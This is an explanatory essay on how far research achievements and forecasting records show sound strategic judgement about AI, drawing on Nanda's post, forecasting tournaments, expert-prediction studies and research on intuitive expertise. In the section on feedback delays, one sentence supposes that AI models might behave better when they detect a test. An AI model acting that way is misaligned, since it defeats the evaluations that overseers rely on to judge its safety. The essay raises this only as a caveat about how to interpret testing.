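# Track Records as Evidence of Strategic Judgement About AI

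## What does it mean to call a track record weak evidence?

A track record is a person's history of results in some line of work. People who cannot check a claim often look to the track record of the person making it. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), they look mostly at the person's research achievements and the accuracy of their past predictions. The claims can concern very large questions, such as how dangerous AI is, what will happen as it grows more capable, and what governments and companies should do about it. Researchers disagree about how much a listener can learn from either kind of record about such questions.

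Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to work out what goes on inside AI models by studying their internal computations. In his March 2025 blog post *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, he writes that when he gives a talk about interpretability, someone in the audience tends to ask whether the field will really help with alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems act as people intend, or whether any of it matters if some AI companies don't take alignment seriously. He tries to answer, and he thinks people take his answers far too seriously.

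Nanda calls this "undue deference". Deference means adopting someone's conclusion because of who holds it, without having checked the reasons. Everyone does this, often sensibly. A patient who takes the pills a doctor recommends is deferring to someone with training and experience in that kind of decision. Nanda objects that his audiences have seen him do good research and infer that he is also good at strategy. He grants that good research is some evidence of good judgement on the big picture. But experiments frequently correct an interpretability researcher's mistakes, while someone with a mistaken view of the next few decades may never encounter the fact that would expose it. Strategy also requires knowledge, such as of politics and economics, that nobody needs to write a good interpretability paper.

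In the summary at the top of the post, Nanda calls a track record weak evidence, but a few paragraphs later he calls it "moderate evidence, but far from sufficient". He gives no figure that would decide between the two. The post also contains no data; Nanda argues from experience, which he is well placed to have. Under either description, a listener who knows only that the speaker is a good researcher does not yet know whether the speaker is good at strategy.

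Evidence for a claim is weak when it would turn up almost as often if the claim were false. Many researchers with good strategic judgement have strong publication lists. If Nanda is right, so do many with poor strategic judgement, so a listener can learn little about a speaker's judgement from the list. Suppose the listener starts out thinking that one speaker in five has good strategic judgement. On learning that this speaker wrote a celebrated paper, the listener might reasonably raise the estimate to one in four. Raising it to nine in ten would treat the paper as strong evidence. Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the change. Leaving the estimate unchanged would also be a mistake, because weak evidence still counts. Several weak pieces can add up if they are independent, but praise from five admirers who all have the same famous paper in mind is not independent.

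### Research records, forecasting records and strategic judgement

A research record consists of results, papers, citations and prizes. Nanda gives more weight to ground-breaking work, especially from someone who has done it several times, because a single success could be luck. His example is Chris Olah, whose early "circuits" work traced how small groups of artificial neurons combine to do a recognisable job. He thinks even a record like Olah's is better evidence that a person can pursue an ambitious research goal than that they can identify which goals will matter once AI matches human abilities in all areas.

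A forecasting record is the scored accuracy of someone's past predictions. Unlike a research record, it includes the person's misses, which matters when deciding how far to trust it. Researchers tend not to publish failed projects, so an outsider reading a list of papers sees mostly successes. Tournament forecasters must give numerical predictions in advance, and the organisers count every one.

Strategic judgement is skill at big-picture questions about AI: what matters, what will happen if we act one way or another, and what to do. Examples include how large the risk of catastrophe is, which safety work will turn out to matter, and whether slowing AI development would help. When somebody says that a well-known figure "has been right before", they may mean that she had a good hunch about an experiment or predicted an election. Neither is the same as having judged one of these three questions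 well.

### How forecasts are scored

Nobody can score a forecast until its question resolves, meaning that it has a definite answer. Much of what people ordinarily say about the future therefore can't be scored. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. A pundit whose prediction looks wrong can also claim that the event almost happened or that it still will. Tournaments prevent both problems by asking for the probability of a clearly defined event by a deadline.

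The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who said 80% about an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on that question. Someone who says 50% on every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
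|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

The squaring has a purpose. As Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, explain, forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting exactly what they believe. Write p for the probability a forecaster really holds and f for the one the forecaster states. The expected score is

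p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p),

and this is smallest when f equals p. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so expects a score of 0.21. Rounding up to certainty raises the expected score to 0.30, and retreating to 50% raises it to 0.25. With the plain gap in place of the squared one, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for honesty and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so exaggeration would pay.

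The term p(1 − p) remains however good the forecaster is. It reflects real uncertainty in the question, so a Brier score means little unless one knows how hard the questions were. Kučinskas and colleagues report a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.086 for a group of top human forecasters on ForecastBench, a standing set of forecasting questions. They explain that a person who put about 71% on everything that happened and about 29% on everything that did not would get the same score.

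Calibration is a separate property, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated person says 80% on ten occasions, about eight of the ten events occur. (With exactly eight, the average Brier score is 0.16.) Judging calibration takes many forecasts, because a single 80% forecast that fails is no sign of bad calibration. Calibration alone also isn't enough to make forecasts useful. If one in ten events in a set of questions happens, a person who answers 10% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events to expect. Good forecasters also assign high probabilities to the events that happen.

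### Where superforecasters come from

A superforecaster is a generalist with a top record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The label comes from a contest run from 2011 to 2015 by a research agency of the US intelligence community, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions in it. The questions included oil prices, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project, launched by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat four other academic teams. Each year the project grouped the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams and called them "super forecasters". In the second year there were five teams of twelve.

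Experts whom the project consulted disagreed beforehand about whether selecting the top forecasters would work. Some expected them to fall back toward the average, as people do when they have reached the top by luck. Instead, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that these superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years running, across hundreds of questions. This is the best reason to take a forecasting record seriously. But the superforecasters were also given a flattering title and grouped together, and Tetlock and colleagues themselves ask how well they would have done without the label. Their later scores therefore reflect some mixture of the skill that got them chosen and the treatment they received afterwards.

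Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'* reports that the label "superforecaster" is now a trademark, although finding such people was not an aim of the research. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* is more useful for anyone who wants to apply the label to AI. It lists what correlated with accuracy in the tournament, starting with past performance "in the same broad domain".

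### Which strategic questions could anyone score?

The risk of catastrophe can be turned into a forecasting question by adding a definition and a date, but scoring the forecasts would still settle very little. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If no catastrophe happens, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.01. Both scores are excellent, because both people expected no catastrophe. If one does happen, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. In either case, the result would come decades too late to be useful.

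People can only partly score predictions about whether a line of safety work will matter. They can check whether AI companies are using a given technique by a given year, but it is harder to judge how much good the technique did, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Interpretability is a current example. In 2025 an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, described a "change of heart" in Nanda, who still thought the field would be very useful, but in a different way than he had first expected. That December Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to more direct work on problems that stand in the way of advanced AI going well. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar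 turn at the AI company Anthropic, from a long-term programme aimed at full understanding to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

So a listener who had deferred to these researchers a few years earlier, on the question that Nanda's audiences ask, would have adopted a view that the researchers themselves later revised. The revision did not make their research records any worse, and it does not prove that the earlier view was a bad one. Some of Lindsey's reasons concern changes in the world. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes tools for looking inside them more urgent. Changing course in response may well be good judgement, but there is no scoring rule that could confirm it.

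The question whether slowing AI development would help is the hardest of the three to score, because it compares two histories and only one of them will happen. A forecaster can give a conditional forecast, which is the probability of one event given that another happens, such as the chance of a serious AI accident by 2035 if governments impose a slowdown. If they do impose one, that forecast can be scored, but the matching forecast for a world without a slowdown never can, and the answer depends on the difference between the two. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* mentions a later IARPA tournament on counterfactual forecasting, in which participants considered what would have followed had history gone differently. Even if both probabilities were known, people would still have to agree on what counts as help, and on how to weigh a delayed cure for a disease against a smaller chance of disaster.

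### How readers answered Nanda

A reader asked Nanda how to evaluate a strategic claim if research success is a poor guide. The reader added that many people with proven strategic sense are also participants with their own agendas, so one cannot take what they say at face value. Nanda had no great answer. He noted that the people who seem competent disagree a lot, so they cannot all be very right. The best methods he had found were to look for people with a good record of non-trivial predictions, and for people whose picture of the world seemed coherent and kept producing predictions that looked correct, though he thought the second method gave more false positives. He gave particular credit to people who had held positions in his own field that he once thought ridiculous and later came to accept.

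Another reader, who works in AI policy, preferred to look for people who had influenced government decisions or had spotted an important idea years before others saw the need for it. Nanda doubted that influence was the same skill, since plenty of influential politicians have been incompetent in other ways. He regarded early spotting as a special case of a good forecasting record. The reader agreed, but noted that Brier scores don't capture it.

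A different objection was that Nanda had misread his audiences, and that hardly anyone at a talk mistakes research skill for strategic skill. On this view, they want the inside knowledge, connections and latest thinking among insiders that a person of high standing in the field can offer. Interviewers likewise ask film stars and athletes about world affairs, though no one supposes that acting trains a person in geopolitics. This objection is probably partly right, but it has as little data behind it as Nanda's own account. The reader who made it also admitted to thinking, during one of Nanda's sessions, that Nanda had come top of his class in mathematics at Cambridge, that smart people are right about lots of things, and that he might therefore have the answer. That is very close to the inference Nanda was complaining about. People who come to a talk for inside knowledge can also adopt the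 speaker's opinions.

A person's standing in a field may also be some evidence of the quality of their views. One researcher pointed out that prominent people get access to confidential material and to other well-informed people, which improves their views whether or not they started with any gift for strategy. But they also attract more people who want to persuade them.

Some readers doubted that the warning could change much. One argued that a layperson has no better authority to turn to than a researcher. According to another reply, a listener who discounts every expert equally will still prefer the same experts in the same order, but should be much less certain of anything learned from them.

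## Do successful researchers predict better than other people?

Nanda argues from experience, but several research teams have collected data on the narrower question of whether accomplished researchers predict better than less accomplished ones, or than people outside research. Most of the data come from economics and psychology, and nearly all concern predictions that resolve within months. These conditions should favor researchers, so if a long publication list doesn't help someone predict the result of an experiment in their own field, there is less reason to expect it to help them predict the effects of AI over decades.

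### Forecasting a button-pressing experiment

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of an experiment on what makes people work harder. They had run the experiment in May 2015 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each of the 9,861 participants earned a dollar for pressing the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, and scored a point for each pair of presses. The instructions came in 18 versions that differed in essentially one paragraph. Some promised a bonus of a set number of cents per 100 points, some delayed the bonus, and others offered a donation to charity or a comparison with other participants. About 550 people read each version, which was enough to measure its effect precisely.

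That July DellaVigna and Pope wrote to 314 behavioural economists, other economists and psychologists, found mostly through conference programmes. Each expert saw the average score for three versions (no bonus, 1 cent and 10 cents per 100 points) and forecast the other 15. DellaVigna and Pope did not look at those 15 results until the experts had answered. They promised five randomly chosen forecasters $1,000 each, minus a penalty that grew with the square of their errors, so a chosen forecaster who missed every score by 200 points would have received $800.

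The experts predicted well as a group. Their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores and missed by about 5% of a typical score. A single expert missed by nearly twice as much, and the average forecast beat 96% of the individual experts. Averaging the forecasts of a handful of experts was enough to get most of this gain. Averaging reduces error when people err in different directions. If the true score is 2,000 and two experts say 1,800 and 2,100, their errors are 200 and 100, but the average of their forecasts is off by 50.

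| Experts in the average | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 169 |
| 5 | 114 |
| 20 | 99 |
| 208 | 93 |

DellaVigna and Pope tested whether the usual signs of expertise were associated with more accurate predictions. They looked at academic rank, citations, field, publications on the topic, and experience of running studies on Mechanical Turk, and found that none was. Associate and full professors did slightly worse than assistant professors, and PhD students did about as well as assistant professors. The third of the experts with the fewest citations was the most accurate.

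Experts with more citations forecast less accurately, but this relationship was not statistically significant once the analysis also included rank and field, so it does not show that fame makes people worse at forecasting. Haste does not seem to explain the lower accuracy either, since the highly cited experts did not rush the survey, and among experts the measures of effort did not predict accuracy.

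The test of topic knowledge is more convincing because it compares each expert's predictions on topics they have published on with their predictions on other topics. An economist who has published on delayed rewards but never on charity, for example, is a specialist for only some versions of the experiment. Having published on a topic made no detectable difference to accuracy, and the data were precise enough to rule out an improvement of 8 points, about 5% of the typical error.

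### Experts against non-experts

DellaVigna and Pope asked 158 undergraduates, 160 business students and 762 Mechanical Turk workers the same 15 questions. The experts made the smallest errors. The undergraduates' errors were somewhat larger, the business students' clearly larger, and the online workers' much larger.

The advantage disappeared when forecasts were judged by whether they put the 15 versions in the right order, from least to most effective. In every group, the typical person's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true one. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged the forecasts within each group, the correlation rose to 0.95 for the online workers and 0.83 for the experts.

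The two results are consistent because non-experts tended to guess consistently too low. Suppose three versions scored 1,800, 1,900 and 2,000, and someone forecast 1,500, 1,600 and 1,700. Each forecast is 300 points too low, but the versions are still ranked correctly. A quarter of the online workers guessed at least 200 points too low overall, while almost none of the experts did.

Someone choosing between policies mostly needs to know how their outcomes rank, while someone drawing up a budget needs the level of each outcome. Ranking is closer to a strategic question because it is about what to do. Academic training gave no advantage in ranking. This result deserves a little less weight because DellaVigna and Pope added the ranking measure at the suggestion of seminar audiences, after registering their other measures. The task was also much easier than strategy, because the experimenters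 had already thought up the options and forecasters only had to compare them.

Evidence of forecasting skill did help identify accurate forecasters. People who were accurate on one version tended to be accurate on the rest. Non-experts whose error on a simple bonus question was 100 points smaller had errors about 30 points smaller on other questions; among experts the difference was 9 points. DellaVigna and Pope used such evidence to pick out the best fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, who beat the experts by 15% on questions not used to select them. A very short forecasting record on the same kind of task was therefore a better guide to accuracy than a long research record.

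When DellaVigna and Pope asked the experts to guess how various groups would do, the experts had expected their most-cited colleagues to be significantly more accurate than the rest. Many of these experts study human judgement, but they made much the same inference that Nanda complains about in his audiences.

### Does this hold beyond one experiment?

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers a wider range of research than the key-pressing experiment, whose results might not generalise. It analysed all 100 projects that researchers had posted on a public prediction platform between 2020 and 2024. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in a project's own field again did not improve accuracy. More confident forecasters were less accurate. As in the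 earlier study, people who did well on one project tended to do well on others.

Forecasters on the platform also overestimated how large the effects would be. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found the same tendency among specialists. Behavioural scientists exaggerate how well interventions work and how often published psychology findings replicate, and their predictions were no better than simple rules of thumb, and often worse. This may be because journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect, so specialists read mostly about interventions that worked. AI safety researchers might overrate safety techniques for the same reason, though this research did not test that.

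*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments in which scientists forecast changes in American society rather than the results of experiments. In the first, which began in May 2020, 86 teams forecast monthly figures for the following year. They could choose among 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for each main party, political polarisation, and prejudice against Asian Americans and African Americans. The organisers gave every team 39 months of past data. The second tournament, that November, drew 120 teams, who had six more months of data and forecast six months ahead.

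To compare such different measures, the organisers divided a team's average error by the average error that a simple method would have made on past data. The method guesses that each month will be the same as the last. If a measure usually moved by 2 points a month and a team missed by 5 on average, the team scored 2.5. Lower scores are better, and a score of 1 means that the team's average error equalled the simple method's error on the past data. The scientists' average score was above 1 on nine of the 12 measures in the first tournament and on eight in the second. This comparison favours the simple method, because its errors came from calm years, while the scientists were forecasting the first year of a pandemic.

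Comparisons over the same months are fairer. The Forecasting Collaborative gave the same data to 802 members of the public, and the scientists were not significantly more accurate overall across the 12 measures. They did better on four: life satisfaction, polarisation, and two measures of how strongly people associate careers with men. A stricter analysis found substantial evidence of an advantage only for life satisfaction.

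The scientists also competed with three simple statistical methods: taking the historical average, drawing a straight line through past data, and a random walk, which starts from the latest figure and adds changes like those seen before. The scientists beat all three on only one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second, though the straight line beat them on polarisation in the second. Beating all three is a demanding standard, since nobody knows beforehand which simple method will do best. The scientists beat the average of the three methods on three measures in the first tournament and seven in the second.

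About half the teams relied on theory or intuition rather than statistical modelling of past data. In the first tournament, those teams did no better than the public, while teams that used the data did better. Simple statistical models outperformed complicated ones, and a team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

The Forecasting Collaborative found that teams were more accurate if a member had published on the measure they were forecasting, whereas DellaVigna and Pope found no such benefit. But these publications explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy, and teams chose which measures to forecast, so those with publications may have differed in other ways. Experience in earlier forecasting competitions helped by a similarly small amount. Neither study found a benefit from topic publications large enough to be much use in picking a forecaster.

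On 11 of the 12 measures, teams that did well in the first forecasting tournament were only slightly more likely to do well in the second. Only one of the first tournament's top teams was among the winners again.

### Comparing people who are all accomplished

Some of these studies could have missed a real benefit of accomplishment. Everyone on DellaVigna and Pope's list of experts had already come far enough in research to appear at the right conferences, and comparing them with one another cannot reveal an advantage they all share. Similarly, height helps in basketball, but it is a poor guide to which professional players are best because nearly all of them are tall.

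Statisticians call this restriction of range, and its effect is easy to calculate. Let r be the correlation between research success and accuracy in the whole population, and let u be the spread of research success within the group studied, as a fraction of the spread in the population. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation within the group is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

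A fairly strong correlation of 0.5 in the population falls to about 0.23 within a group that has 40% of the population's spread. A correlation that modest is easier to miss in a sample of 208 people who each answer 15 noisy questions.

The comparison with non-experts avoids part of this problem because it includes people with no research record. Experts did moderately better than non-experts on levels but no better on rankings. So academic training may well help people to predict, but the data don't support preferring the most celebrated member of a profession to an ordinary one. The audience at a talk on interpretability is often choosing between a famous researcher and other researchers whose names they don't know, rather than between experts and non-experts.

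### What AI researchers expected of AI

Few studies have directly tested how well AI researchers predict the results of AI experiments. Surveys of their expectations about AI progress are more common. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research project that since 2016 has surveyed people who publish at top AI venues. The first survey had 352 respondents, and the one in 2023 had 2,778. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026) presents the project's December 2024 survey, which covers when AI will match human abilities, how fast it will progress, and how good or bad the consequences will be.

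One question was when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

AI then advanced in mathematics much faster than the median researcher had expected. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, and that the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts. It also reports that by early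 December AI-assisted work had produced solutions to several of the Millennium Prize problems, although the prizes remained unclaimed. The first result of this kind came after 21 months, while the median forecast had been about 30 years.

This was a bad miss, but a median date doesn't show exactly how bad. Someone who thinks an event will probably happen by 2054 may still give it some chance of happening by 2026, and the Brier score depends on that chance. Todd says he had put the probability at 7% by the end of 2027. His score on that question is (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86, while someone who said 50% would have scored 0.25. He says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and many AI researchers may have assumed the same.

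If these researchers shared a mistaken assumption, asking more of them would not have helped. Averaging improved the forecasts of DellaVigna and Pope's experts because their errors pointed in different directions, but people who share a mistaken assumption all err in the same direction. For the same reason, it would be unfair to count this as more than a thousand separate failures, when it is one question on which a whole profession was too cautious.

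The median also doesn't show whether the more eminent respondents were less accurate than the others, or whether outsiders would have done better. Comparisons between AI experts and other forecasters have had mixed results. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress by more than AI experts did, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes earlier forecasts in which the experts were less accurate.

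People often cite the same series of surveys as expert opinion on the danger of AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a median estimate from 2023 of a 5% chance of human extinction or something similar, and 10% on one version of the question. It is hard to tell from the miss on mathematics whether that figure is too high or too low. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI systems safe, but more capable systems might also help with that work. The miss is a reason to be less confident in the 5%, but not much of a reason to raise or lower it.

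### Three laureates

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls for reducing that risk to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun did not sign, and has publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

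All three have the Turing Award, so it doesn't help in choosing between their views about extinction, where two of them disagree with the third. The award may be a reason to hear each of them out, and it is a very good one on a technical question about neural networks. The two-to-one split adds little evidence, because three people are a tiny sample and these three have known each other's work for decades, so their opinions are not independent. Whoever turns out to be closest to the truth, at least one person with this research record has been far from it on one of the largest questions in the field.

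The disagreement extends beyond these three. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the researchers at leading AI companies that it would bring explosive growth. Company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, or they may have chosen to work at these companies because they already expected dramatic progress, and it is impossible to tell from their publication records which explanation is right.

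### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists this prediction as missed. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

A single miss is weak evidence about anyone's judgement. By September 2026 the website's editors had marked four of the five predictions they had settled as missed, but they pick the "loudest" predictions, which are hardly a fair sample of what AI experts expect. Hinton had also worked on neural networks for decades while much of the field thought they were a dead end. He was right about their promise, though no tournament recorded that judgement.

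The radiology remark is more useful as an example of how a technical forecast can turn into advice. Hinton's research is closely related to whether software can read a scan better than a radiologist. But whether hospitals should stop training radiologists also depends on how many scans doctors will order, what other work radiologists do, and who is responsible for a missed tumour. A hospital that followed the advice in 2016 could have run short of radiologists even if Hinton had been exactly right about the software.

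## What does strategic judgement need that research success does not show?

Research on expertise helps explain how Hinton could know so much about neural networks and still give poor advice about training radiologists. People become good at a type of judgement when the situations they face follow stable patterns and they learn quickly and clearly whether they were right. A scientist can spend twenty years doing research under these conditions and get almost no such practice on strategic questions.

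### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman became known for demonstrating errors in human judgement, and Gary Klein for studying how experienced fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. The two psychologists spent several years examining their differences and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argue that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice and rapid, unambiguous feedback on whether their judgements were right.

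Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, because infections produce early signs and the nurses have seen enough sick babies to learn them. Researchers found that some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but careful interviews revealed the signs they were using. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

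Stock traders get plenty of practice, but their environment does not meet the other condition. If public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. People can still develop good judgement under uncertainty. Poker players lose many hands they played well, but the game has regularities, and good players win more over time.

Kahneman and Klein group long-term political forecasting with stock picking. They cite Tetlock's finding that highly educated, experienced experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, and they conclude that the task is impossible. That is probably too gloomy for AI strategy as a whole, because some of what a strategist needs to know has many precedents, such as how companies behave when safety costs them money. But a claim about the effects of AI policy over decades is much more like a long-term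 political forecast than like a nurse's judgement about a baby.

One profession can include both kinds of task. Kahneman and Klein call the resulting uneven skill "fractionated expertise", and they think it is the rule among professionals. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman particularly worries that such people get good feedback on their short-term work, which makes them confident, while the feedback on their long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". An AI researcher who has been right about hundreds of experiments could easily carry that confidence into a discussion of what governments will do.

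Researchers can't spot the problem from how certain they feel, because confidence often depends on how coherent a person's information is, whatever its quality. This complicates Nanda's suggestion of looking for people with a coherent picture of the world. A theory of how AI will develop can be coherent because the person who holds it has ignored everything that doesn't fit.

Klein is more hopeful about experts who get clear feedback and suffer directly from their mistakes. He finds that such experts, including weather forecasters and engineers, tend to refuse to answer questions outside their competence. Nanda shows some of the same caution when he warns about his own strategic answers.

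### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called an environment "kind" if it gives people accurate and plentiful feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or misleading. *is teaching a wicked game*, a teacher's blog post, quotes his example of a kind environment, that of a meteorologist who knows a lot about how weather develops, has current data, and soon learns whether her forecast was right. Hogarth contrasted her with an emergency room doctor, who also knows a lot but must decide fast and may never hear how patients did after they went home or to another ward.

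Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's story of an early twentieth-century physician who was often sure that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease, and each success would have made him more confident.

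In AI policy, a warning can change whether the event it predicts happens. Suppose an adviser warns that a rival country is about to race for advanced AI, and persuades the government to speed up first. The rival sees this and speeds up too. The adviser now seems to have been right, although the rival might have done nothing if left alone. Conversely, if a warning about an accident leads a company to fix the fault, no accident follows and the warning looks like a false alarm.

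*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* defines the terms slightly differently, by comparing the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they use what they learned. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches closely, and wicked if it doesn't. By this definition, a researcher can learn in an excellent laboratory and still be in a wicked environment when someone at a talk asks about government policy, because what they learned in the laboratory was about something else.

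### How soon would a mistake show?

Suppose an interpretability researcher thinks a certain pattern of activity inside a language model represents that a text is in French. She runs the model on a few thousand sentences in several languages. If the pattern also appears for Spanish, she knows within minutes that she was wrong. If it appears only for French, she suppresses it and checks whether the model can still continue a French text. If it does so as well as before, the pattern accompanies French but the model doesn't depend on it.

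If the model does get worse at French, she suppresses randomly chosen patterns of the same size. These may do just as much damage, in which case her result shows only that interfering with a model harms it. Finally, a colleague tries French sentences without accented letters, and the pattern disappears, because she had found a detector for accents. She could make and correct all these mistakes in a week. Some errors will survive, because a test catches only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for, but she has had four chances to learn something.

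Now suppose she says in a talk that governments should make AI companies submit their models to outside testing before release, because this would prevent serious accidents. We will know in a few years whether a legislature passes such a law, but that depends on politics and is little evidence of whether testing works. Companies may technically obey the law while giving the testers too little time or access. If the testers report few dangerous models, that could be because the models are safe, the tests are poor, or the models behave better when they detect a test.

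Even the number of accidents would be hard to interpret. Say the country had been averaging three serious AI accidents a year, and had one in the year after the law took effect. If the law made no difference and accidents happen independently of one another, the chance of a year with one accident or none is

e⁻³(1 + 3) ≈ 0.20,

so a useless law would appear to have worked about one time in five. Several good years in a row would be more persuasive, but companies might have improved their testing anyway, or moved their riskiest work abroad.

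A researcher who runs two informative experiments a week gets about 1,000 corrections in ten years, while a strategist whose claims take five years to settle gets two rounds of correction. The strategist can follow several claims at once, but she has only two chances to apply what she learned from earlier ones.

### Chemists in charge of Soviet farming

The difference in feedback explains why strategic skill is hard to acquire, but it doesn't show what accomplished scientists do when given a strategic problem. The psychologist James Voss and two colleagues published an experiment on this in 1983. *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) gives the wording of the task. Participants had to imagine that they headed the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture, that crop productivity had been low for several years, and that they were now responsible for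 raising it. They explained aloud how they would do it.

*Das Lösen schlecht strukturierter Probleme* (Voss, 1990), a review of research on problems without a clearly defined goal or method, describes how four groups approached such a problem: political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialised in other areas such as Latin America, members of a university chemistry department, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

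The Soviet specialists began by working out what the problem was. They went through its history, asked why earlier attempts had failed, and listed the constraints on any solution. Then they proposed a few general measures. One was to invest more capital in farming, which they expected to bring better transport and storage and spare parts for tractors. They explained why it would work, raised objections, and answered them.

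The undergraduates mostly skipped the analysis and listed specific remedies, such as crop rotation. The specialists thought such remedies addressed minor parts of the problem, which a broader solution would take care of. The chemists had doctorates and academic posts, as the specialists did, but they answered much like the undergraduates. The political scientists from other areas analysed the problem as the Soviet specialists did, but gave shorter arguments for their solutions because they knew less about the country.

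Voss and his colleagues thought the chemists lacked either knowledge of the subject or familiarity with how political scientists approach a problem. Schunn and Anderson add that the chemists may have had the right reasoning skills but too little knowledge to apply them. When a reaction gives a poor yield, a chemist probably asks why earlier attempts failed. But that question is hard to ask about Soviet farming without knowing what the earlier attempts were.

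The experiment shows that the chemists reasoned differently from political scientists, but it can't show whose advice would have grown more wheat, because nobody tried the proposals. Voss himself says that such problems have no provably correct solution, and that the test of a good answer is whether experts in the field agree with it. Specialists are bound to look good by that test. Tetlock's forecasters also knew a great deal about politics, but that did not make their long-term predictions accurate.

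In another study by Voss and colleagues, people who had been to college answered questions about car prices, the government deficit and inflation better than people who hadn't, while having taken one or two economics courses made no difference. This suggests that general education helps, so a successful researcher may reason about strategy better than the average person. But the chemists had far more education than the undergraduates and did not do visibly better on the question about Soviet farming.

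### Nanda's list of skills

Nanda lists what he thinks good strategic judgement about AI requires, and much of it is the kind of knowledge the chemists lacked. He begins with clear thinking about difficult conceptual questions. He considers this skill rare and says empirical research uses it only somewhat. Many of the research projects he has worked on felt to him like taking easy opportunities. A person can build a respectable list of publications by applying a known method to one new model after another.

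He thinks strategists need less technical knowledge than one might expect. They need to know enough to notice when they are saying something deeply confused, or to have experts at hand who will notice for them. They also need some idea of what a technique may eventually do and what its limits are. Writing efficient code is crucial in research, but he thinks it matters little for strategy except where it builds intuition.

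Time spent thinking about the problem also helps, and researchers get a lot of it because many of their colleagues think about AI safety all day. But Nanda warns that people's opinions largely reflect those of the people they talk to most. He does think it's sensible to defer to experienced researchers about what people in the field believe, because they hear it first-hand.

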